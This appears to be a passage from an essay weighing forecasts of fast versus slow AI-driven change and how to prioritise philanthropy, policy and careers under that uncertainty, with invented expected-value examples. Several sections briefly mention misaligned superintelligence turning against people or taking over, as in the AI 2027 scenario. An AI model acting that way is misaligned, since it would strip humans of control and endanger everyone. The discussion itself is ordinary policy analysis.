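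This is the most useful of the replies, because most rapid-change forecasts predict when a technology will arrive and don't rank our century against all others. The heavy burden of proof then falls on the last two of Karnofsky's estimates, for which he offers no similar calculation. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, thinks that AI might meet an agreed definition of AGI without changing the world very much, even if earlier generations would have taken it for magic. Someone who agrees with Sempere could accept Karnofsky's dates for AI and still think our century is one of many important centuries.

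### A brief dangerous period?

Many people who think our time is decisive believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. They think technology has made it possible for humanity to destroy itself, but that if we survive the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad argues that the case for putting extinction risk above everything else depends on this fall.

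Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model in which every century is worth the same and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The future is then worth (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, which is only four if the risk is 20% a century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth a tenth of a century, because later dangers would probably cause extinction soon anyway. Pessimism about the future therefore doesn't make prevention more valuable, and if centuries become more valuable over time, pessimism makes prevention less valuable.

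A time of perils changes the result if it is short. The table uses Thorstad's formula and the assumption that the risk falls from 20% to 0.1% a century once that period ends.

| How long the high risk lasts | Value of the future, in centuries | Value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% |
|---|---|---|
| One century | 800 | 20 centuries |
| Ten centuries | 111 | 2.8 centuries |
| Fifty centuries | 4 | 0.1 centuries |
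| Forever | 4 | 0.1 centuries |

In a post on the blog Practical Ethics, Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis unlikely. A common argument for it is that people will spread to other planets, so no single disaster could kill everyone. MacAskill doubts that this would help much. The annual chance of a major asteroid strike is only about one in 100 million, and people would probably survive one. Ord estimates the total risk this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it from misaligned superintelligence, which could travel between planets about as easily as people could.

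A superintelligence under reliable human control might keep later dangers in check, but someone would have to build and control it within a few centuries. If no one builds one, new technologies will probably keep creating new dangers, and it is hard to say why the risk should fall so far. Thorstad's doubts are a serious problem for people who think preventing extinction now is worth many times more than, say, reducing poverty. His doubts don't affect predictions of when AI will transform the world, since it could do so by 2040 and leave the world as dangerous as before.

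### Motives for expecting rapid change

Other critics question the motives of people who believe our time is decisive. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer lists Kurzweil, Hanson, Musk and "every tech company CEO", among others, and asks how much of their forecasting comes from a need to feel important, which living in a momentous period would satisfy. He is nearly certain that nobody in 25, 50 or 500 years will regard the first half of this century as a key turning point.

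Scott Alexander, who is also on the list, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He noted that a century is 0.033% of humanity's 300,000 years, not deBoer's 0.33%. The correction makes the coincidence look ten times worse for Alexander's own side, but he denied misunderstanding the principle. Treating our century as a random draw makes sense only for someone who knows nothing else about it, and we know, for example, that ours is one of the first with computers. DeBoer is also making a confident forecast, and the vanity of the people on his list wouldn't make it any more likely to be right.

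Past generations made similar claims. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin more than 2,000 years ago, who urged him to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si exaggerated, but he was right that the moment was important. Qin united China in 221 BC, and emperors ruled there, with interruptions, until 1912.

Failed predictions of the end of the world are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone alive to review them will find that they all failed, whether extinction was always unlikely or humanity was lucky. Failed predictions of other dangers are more informative, because people would have survived to record the ones that came true. MacAskill's 2019 post mentions past alarm over trains, bicycles and horse manure, though he calls these anecdotes and would like someone to study the question properly. Karnofsky reports that optimism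 about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that few experts expected it soon for some time afterwards, so there was no unbroken series of false alarms about AI.

Another complaint is that the belief resembles religious prophecy, in which a small group foresees paradise or destruction, probably within its members' lifetime. The resemblance may help explain why the idea attracts people, and it is a good reason not to treat the number or fervour of believers as evidence. But a belief can resemble a prophecy and still rest on measurements, so a better test is whether believers make predictions that could fail and report the results. The *AI 2027* team did this by estimating that AI had moved at about 65% of the pace in its scenario. The comparison with prophecy would be much fairer for a group that kept moving its date back without ever lowering its confidence.

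The complaint about money is stronger. AI companies need investors, and saying that their product will soon transform the world helps attract them. That is a reason to discount what the companies say about the future. But some of the people with the shortest timelines want governments to hold the companies back, as *AI 2040* proposes. Some of the evidence can also be checked without trusting anyone, as mathematicians can do with OpenAI's proofs.

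### Habits that favour slow change

Rapid-change futurists have an explanation for why others disagree with them. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky says that we are all used to constant growth, even though growth accelerated through much of history. People who have only seen steady change may expect more of it without considering an alternative. This habit may be one reason superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

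But expecting the future to resemble the present is usually sensible. In the same tournament, a program that predicted no change did as well as the typical participant. The habit is a mistake only when people persist in it despite good evidence that conditions have changed, and the dispute is over whether conditions have changed.

Slow-paced futurists also tend to reject some claims because they sound absurd. Karnofsky thinks this reaction usually contains a rough prior. When a founder says that a start-up will be the next Google, we are right to scoff, because almost no start-ups become Google. But he objects to people who dismiss a claim on that basis alone. Presumably some people will live in the most important century, and a rule of dismissing every claim to live in it would mislead them. A rule of accepting every such claim would mislead people in all the other centuries, so we still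 have to look at the evidence.

### How much can a motive tell us?

People's motives affect how much we learn from hearing their opinions. Suppose an AI company has a 90% chance of announcing that superintelligence is near if this is true, and an 80% chance if it is false. A reader who thought it 20% likely before the announcement should then think it about 22% likely. The announcement is nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives no reason to go below 20%. Similarly, we learn very little from a sceptic who would have called the idea absurd whatever the evidence, though the sceptic may still be right.

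Bias can also make a whole body of arguments less convincing. If people are eager to believe that their own time matters, they will more often produce persuasive but mistaken arguments for it. In MacAskill's calculation, raising the rate of such mistakes from 1% to 2% halves the multiplier from 100 to 50. He treated bias in roughly this way, as a reason for caution, and wrote that he didn't like dismissing an argument outright because of it. Readers who suspect bias still have to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research.

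## What should people work on first if the pace is uncertain?

People have to decide what to work on before they know how fast the world will change. Someone who thinks rapid change is unlikely can still sensibly prioritize preparing for it if work done now would help enough should it happen, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though most of them never have a fire.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is choosing how to spend the next ten years. Urgent work, such as preparing governments for an intelligence explosion, does 10 units of good if change is fast and none if it is slow. Durable work, such as training teachers, does 2 units if change is slow but only 0.5 if it is fast, because most of its benefits would come too late. If *p* is the chance of fast change, the expected value is 10*p* for urgent work and 0.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for durable work. These are equal when *p*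 is 2/11.5, or about 17%. If *p* is 20%, urgent work has the higher expected value, even though it has an 80% chance of achieving nothing.

Many current forecasts put the chance of human-level AI by mid-century well above 17%, but the threshold depends heavily on the invented 10.

| Good done by urgent work if change is fast | Good done if change is slow | Urgent work wins if the chance of fast change exceeds |
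|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 9% |
| 10 | 0 | 17% |
| 5 | 0 | 31% |
| 2 | 0 | 57% |
| 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 10 | −1 | 24% |
| 5 | −1 | 40% |

The last two rows cover cases where urgent work does some harm if change is slow, for example by persuading a government to pass a bad law. If urgent work does no more than half a unit of good in a fast future, it is never better than durable work.

Urgent work may also finish too late. If a new regulator takes four years to set up, and half of the fast futures arrive sooner than that, the regulator's expected value in a fast future falls from 10 to 5 and the threshold rises to 31%. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concedes that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some heads of AI companies expect, events may overtake much of the preparation it recommends. A very early forecast therefore favors quick projects over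 slow ones of either kind.

### Could the work wait for better AI?

In Forethought's paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the objection that only alignment needs work now and other preparation can wait. According to this objection, other preparation won't matter if superintelligence turns against people, and if superintelligence does what people want, it can solve the remaining problems better than they could.

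They accept the argument for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand has less point if AI will soon do it much faster, and they see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology. But they think other work loses its value if people put it off:

- A politician or company head could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and the more capable AI that came later would then obey that person.
- Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years.
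- AI researchers can influence companies by refusing to work for them, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.
- Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may have got there well before it.

The point about researchers is the most convincing, because they would probably lose their bargaining power once companies no longer needed their labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse are less convincing when they suggest that the United States and China could promise now to share the benefits of superintelligence, whoever builds it first. They argue that each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but this holds only if a government values its first share of power much more than its last. A government that felt sure of winning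 would have little reason to sign, and the winner would still have to keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that such promises are very hard to make credible, but they are right that nobody could make this bargain after the race was over.

### Lock-in

Urgent work would be worth far more if the next few decades could permanently determine the character of society. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky explains why he thinks this is possible, but calls it one of the weakest parts of his case.

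Rulers have so far failed to stop their societies from changing because they die, younger generations replace older ones, and no government can watch everything. Bad harvests and shortages also upset their plans, and many modern governments want improvement. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could weaken all these sources of change. His extreme example is a society of digital people, minds that run on computers and need not age, whose rulers could program their world to reset itself whenever something important changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a less exotic case, in which a dictator could replace soldiers and officials with copies of one loyal AI system and keep making new copies from the saved original so that its loyalty never faded.

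Competition between societies would be harder to remove. According to a critique on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad. Karnofsky replies that the first country to develop advanced AI might gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries within months, that the great powers might divide up space by treaty, or that settlements in space might be easy to defend. These are guesses, and he says he is far from confident.

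He also points out that a free society has to keep avoiding lock-in, because it may never get to choose again once it chooses lock-in. If the chance of lock-in were 1 in 1,000 each century, there would be a 63% chance of it happening within 1,000 centuries. This is a reason to expect lock-in at some point, but not to expect it soon. Karnofsky thinks that even without lock-in, this century could be people's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something else. That is a good reason to take the change seriously, but a much weaker reason to put it ahead of everything else, because later generations could still correct the mistakes.

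In the invented example, lock-in might raise the value of urgent work in a fast future from 10 to 1,000. Urgent work would then be the better choice whenever the chance of fast change exceeded 0.2%, and almost any precaution would seem justified. But lock-in would make mistakes last as long as successes. If urgent work had a 51% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, its expected value would be only 20. However high the stakes, people who act because of lock-in therefore need good evidence that their actions would help.

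### How crowded is the work?

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that remarkably few important decision-makers had recognized that an intelligence explosion was possible. This strengthens the case for urgent work, because the first people to work on a problem can choose the most useful tasks, leaving less useful ones for those who join later.

With the invented numbers, durable work has an expected value of 1.25 if the chance of fast change is 50%. People should keep moving into urgent work until one more person would do only 2.5 units of good in a fast future, down from the original 10. If the chance is 20%, they should stop when that figure falls to 8.5. The best choice depends on what everyone else is doing, so two people who agree about the forecast can rightly choose different work.

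The same reasoning supports preparing for AGI that arrives in 20 to 50 years. If all funders correctly believe that AGI will probably come within ten years, and each funds only the few projects at the top of its list, they will all choose projects that produce results quickly. Work that would help in 30 years will get no funding, even if there is a substantial chance that AGI arrives then. Researchers may also stop proposing such work because they expect nobody to fund it. This is a strong argument for funding a mix of short-term and long-term work. Some researchers have nothing useful to offer if AGI comes in five years, so they would give up very little by preparing for a later date.

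Money may soon be less scarce. *We need unhobbled donors* predicts that a large amount of philanthropic money will reach the field slowly and unevenly, and argues that smaller donors should fund neglected projects before that money arrives. If that is right, the small number of people preparing is becoming a weaker reason to give money, though narrow subjects may still be neglected. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that almost nobody has tried to work out what legal protections digital minds should have.

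### Saving now to give later

The economist Philip Trammell argues that people who want to do the most good should usually wait to give. He told Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…*, that American shares have returned more than 7% a year over the past century. Money invested at 7% grows about 870-fold in 100 years. Future donors will probably also know more, just as donors today know that bed nets prevent malaria, which no donor could have known two hundred years ago.

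Trammell points out that a 100-year lease on a piece of land costs about 90% as much as buying the land outright, so the right to everything after the first century costs only about 10% of the price. Most people care little about what happens so long after their death, so a patient buyer can get those later years cheaply. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that in the simplest settings patient funders spend nothing early on, while impatient ones spend nothing later. He applied similar reasoning to COVID-19. He thought patient donors should keep saving because governments and other donors were willing to pay for the emergency, and he expected most of the damage to come within a few years.

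A fund that waits for centuries might not survive a war or a revolution. Its trustees might start to serve themselves, or they might follow the founder's wishes too faithfully, as would have happened if the Rhodes Scholarships had stayed limited to white Christian men. Bouchard points out in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025) that poor people could invest a gift themselves and earn the same 7%. If they would rather spend it on a roof or school fees, a donor needs a good reason to overrule them. This is a serious objection to delaying aid for people alive today, but it doesn't apply to saving for people not yet born.

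Rapid change could also defeat a plan to save now and donate later. Suppose that each year brings some chance that money will become useless to donors. At a 7% annual return, saving is worse than giving now once that chance exceeds about 6.5% a year, or 49% over ten years. The calculation leaves out the growth of knowledge, which favours waiting, but it shows that saving is a poor strategy for donors who expect rapid change soon, if money stops mattering after the change.

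In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) assumes that donations stop mattering once transformative AI arrives, and asks how much of a fund to give each year when nobody knows the date. Without investment returns, a donor who gives away a tenth of the original sum each year will have 70% left if AI arrives after three years, but will run out ten years before it arrives if it takes 20.

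MacAskill and Tom Davidson make the opposite assumption. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they suggest that AI investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times in value, and that a large donor should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. AI systems working as researchers could then do work that charities can't hire enough people to do today. They think the case for saving is much weaker for small donors.

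According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill's draft estimated that a large donor might give 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a funding platform for charities, recommends 30% to 50%. It argues that many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their money will grow as quickly as the money a donor saves now. In its example, $1 billion might be half of a year's relevant giving if donated now, but 1% of a trillion dollars a year if donated after growing tenfold. This comparison assumes that only a donor's share of the total matters, although $10 billion of AI labour might achieve a great deal whatever other donors spent.

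Manifund's stronger point is that new organisations need time to find out what works and earn people's trust. MacAskill similarly worries that good philanthropy may depend on real-world lessons that more thinking can't speed up. He also says the best spending now may be spending that helps donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. In practice, the two sides disagree mostly about how much of today's charitable work does that.

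### Help that arrives this year

In 2010, Treder warned against neglecting the poor and sick. He also predicted that problems such as water shortages, a lack of fertile soil and a peak in oil production would grow while people waited for technology to rescue them. The world now produces more oil than it did then, so someone who expects slow progress can still misjudge which problems will get worse.

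His moral point doesn't depend on that list. A child who gets malaria treatment this year benefits whether change is fast or slow. In the invented example, this kind of help might do 2 units of good in either future, so urgent work would beat it only if the chance of fast change exceeded 20%. If urgent work were half as effective as hoped, the threshold would be 40%. Rapid change is a much better reason to give up projects whose benefits would arrive in 2060 than to stop helping people who are ill now.

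The possibility of rapid change can even be a reason to help people sooner. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), the biologist ScienceMon argues for giving generously to global health now, because if superintelligence goes horribly, there will be no chance to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help very badly.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust measures that make sense only if one forecast is right. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. A resilient society can absorb and recover from many kinds of harm, whatever their cause. They also treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, which funders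 can pursue through research on the risks AI poses in use.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, the policy of stopping powerful AI from spreading. Nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. To use invented numbers, one barrier that stops 90% of attacks lets through 10%, while three independent defences that each stop only 60% let through 6.4%.

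That calculation assumes the defences fail independently. A superintelligence that could get past one might well get past all three, and a society can learn from a disaster only if it survives. Resilience is therefore much more convincing as a response to criminals using AI than as a response to the takeover that *AI 2027* describes.

Building resilience also requires many more people to act. Downes, who summarises Kapoor's case, lists this as the main objection. A government can regulate a handful of AI companies much more easily than it can improve the security of every hospital and water company. In the Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, but warn that without this investment they may have to take harsher and less effective measures later. So on their own view, some of this work is urgent because it will take years.

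LawAI, a research institute, uses the term "radical optionality" for policies that preserve flexibility while the path of AI is uncertain. Such policies are attractive when waiting does little harm, but keeping every option open can also mean missing the chance to set a precedent.

### Animal campaigns

Animal advocates disagree about whether to plan for a world that still has ordinary farms. Some expect AI to make cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, much cheaper while farm lobbies keep campaigning to ban it. They want to keep skilled campaigners ready for that fight, teach charity staff to use AI, and study which species companies might farm next.

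Others think this future makes no sense. AI that could replace scientists would also be better than people at campaigning and analysing policy, and today's lobbies and laws might not last once it arrived. Training staff to use AI would be worthwhile only until AI could do the work without them.

This is a strong objection to detailed plans for the decades after AGI, but AI's ability to do something doesn't mean governments would allow it. If people remained in charge, both a farm lobby defending a ban and the advocates opposing it could use AI.

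The objection also matters much less for campaigns that pay off soon. Suppose a campaign gets a million hens out of cages from 2028 onwards. If factory farming continues for 30 years after that, the hens gain 30 million years of better life. If AI ends factory farming in 2034, they gain six million, which may still be well worth the cost. But a research programme that would make cultivated meat cheaper in 2045 would lose all its value if factory farming ended in 2034. Advocates who want to prepare for fast change could instead work on whether advanced AI takes animals' interests into account, and on preventing the lock-in of values that ignore those interests.

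### Projections to 2100

Governments use projections that run to the end of the century to plan pensions, power grids and sea walls. The United Nations' 2024 projections show the world's population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Even in the richest of the economic pathways behind most climate projections, world output grows by only about 3% a year over the century. In the OECD's climate scenarios, growth is lower, at 1.3% a year after 2050. None of these projections includes explosive growth, a cure for ageing or a catastrophe caused by AI.

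If the economy grew 3% a year, it would be about nine times as large in 2100 as in 2025. At 30% a year, it would become 14 times as large in a decade. The projections therefore cover only what would happen if present patterns changed gradually.

Planners can make good use of both slow-paced and rapid-change forecasts without settling the debate over AI. A sea wall that will protect a city by 2040 is worth building on almost any forecast, and engineers can give it foundations strong enough for a higher wall later. Postponing cuts in emissions because AI may soon make them cheap is much riskier. If that doesn't happen, people will have to live with the extra warming, which is very hard to reverse.

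### Skills and savings

In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan described people in Silicon Valley who are trying to get rich before AI makes their skills worthless. He recommended instead building skills that complement AI, along with judgement and taste. He argued that if AI amplifies human work and doesn't replace it, people who chase money now will miss perhaps the best time in history to build such skills.

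He considers only one of two possible mistakes. Someone who starts ten years of training for a profession that AI takes over in the sixth year has also chosen badly. Skills that become useful within a year or two limit the loss in both cases, whereas very long training depends more on change being slow.

Uncertainty about the pace of change is a weak reason to stop saving. Someone who saves a tenth of their income and then sees AI make everyone rich has given up some pleasures for a few years, while someone who saves nothing may be poor for decades in old age if change is slow. Savings would also help anyone who lost their job to AI before it made everyone rich.

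Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, advises people trying to reduce the risks of AI to work in the "Fast World" but not to live in it. People who believe that time is short can come to see every opportunity as one of the last, and spend money they later wish they had kept. She also doesn't want worry about how little time is left to spoil a friend's engagement. Her advice is sensible even for people who expect radical change very soon, since their forecasts may be wrong and ordinary life will continue in the meantime.

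### Preparing too early and too late

RAND's review compares the consequences of preparing for AGI too early and too late. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s would still have their technical experts and means of testing AI. This seems to favour preparing early.

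But some preparation does harm. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than start-ups can, so premature regulation may concentrate power in the companies it is meant to restrain. It may also hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count inventions that people never made. RAND's researchers therefore favour measures useful on any timeline. They want governments to say openly which other policies depend on a particular forecast, and to reconsider those policies as evidence arrives.

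The signal for when to act also depends on the policy. RAND's review argues that security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests before its release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even before it is released. Governments can wait for signs of job losses before giving workers extra help, but they need years to set up better unemployment insurance and retraining, so they should build these systems in advance.

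MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to agree on a trigger in advance, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that a series of modest steps doesn't pass unnoticed. RAND's review suggests a similar threshold for rethinking plans but warns against automatic responses. AI has passed professional exams and many other milestones without a dramatic change in policy. The trigger would also be hard to apply, because a company's estimate of how much research its AI "leads" doesn't show how much of the work the AI does.

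### Measures both sides accept

In their joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team supported several measures that would be useful whichever side is right.

| Measure | Use if change is fast | Use if change is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of AI companies | Auditors may find dangerous abilities before release | Auditors can catch unreliable products |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can reveal a secret intelligence explosion | Staff can report ordinary misconduct |
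| Technical experts in government | Officials can recognise warning signs in time | Officials can buy and regulate AI more sensibly |
| Legal protection for outside safety researchers | More people look for signs of misalignment | More people look for everyday faults |
| Use of AI by defenders | They learn to resist AI-assisted attacks early | They improve ordinary computer security |

They also agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.

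The list doesn't include slowing AI down, which *AI 2040* recommends and which would mean giving up a great deal if the danger turned out to be small. Both sides' acceptance of the listed measures shows that they require little sacrifice and are broadly useful, but not that they would be enough to handle superintelligence.

Both sides are also working on ways to tell early whether change will be fast or slow. In the invented example, with a 20% chance of fast change, urgent work has an expected value of 2 and durable work has 1.7. Someone who could learn the pace before choosing would do urgent work if change were fast and durable work if it were slow, raising the expected value to 3.6. This gain depends on learning the pace while there is still time to do the urgent work.
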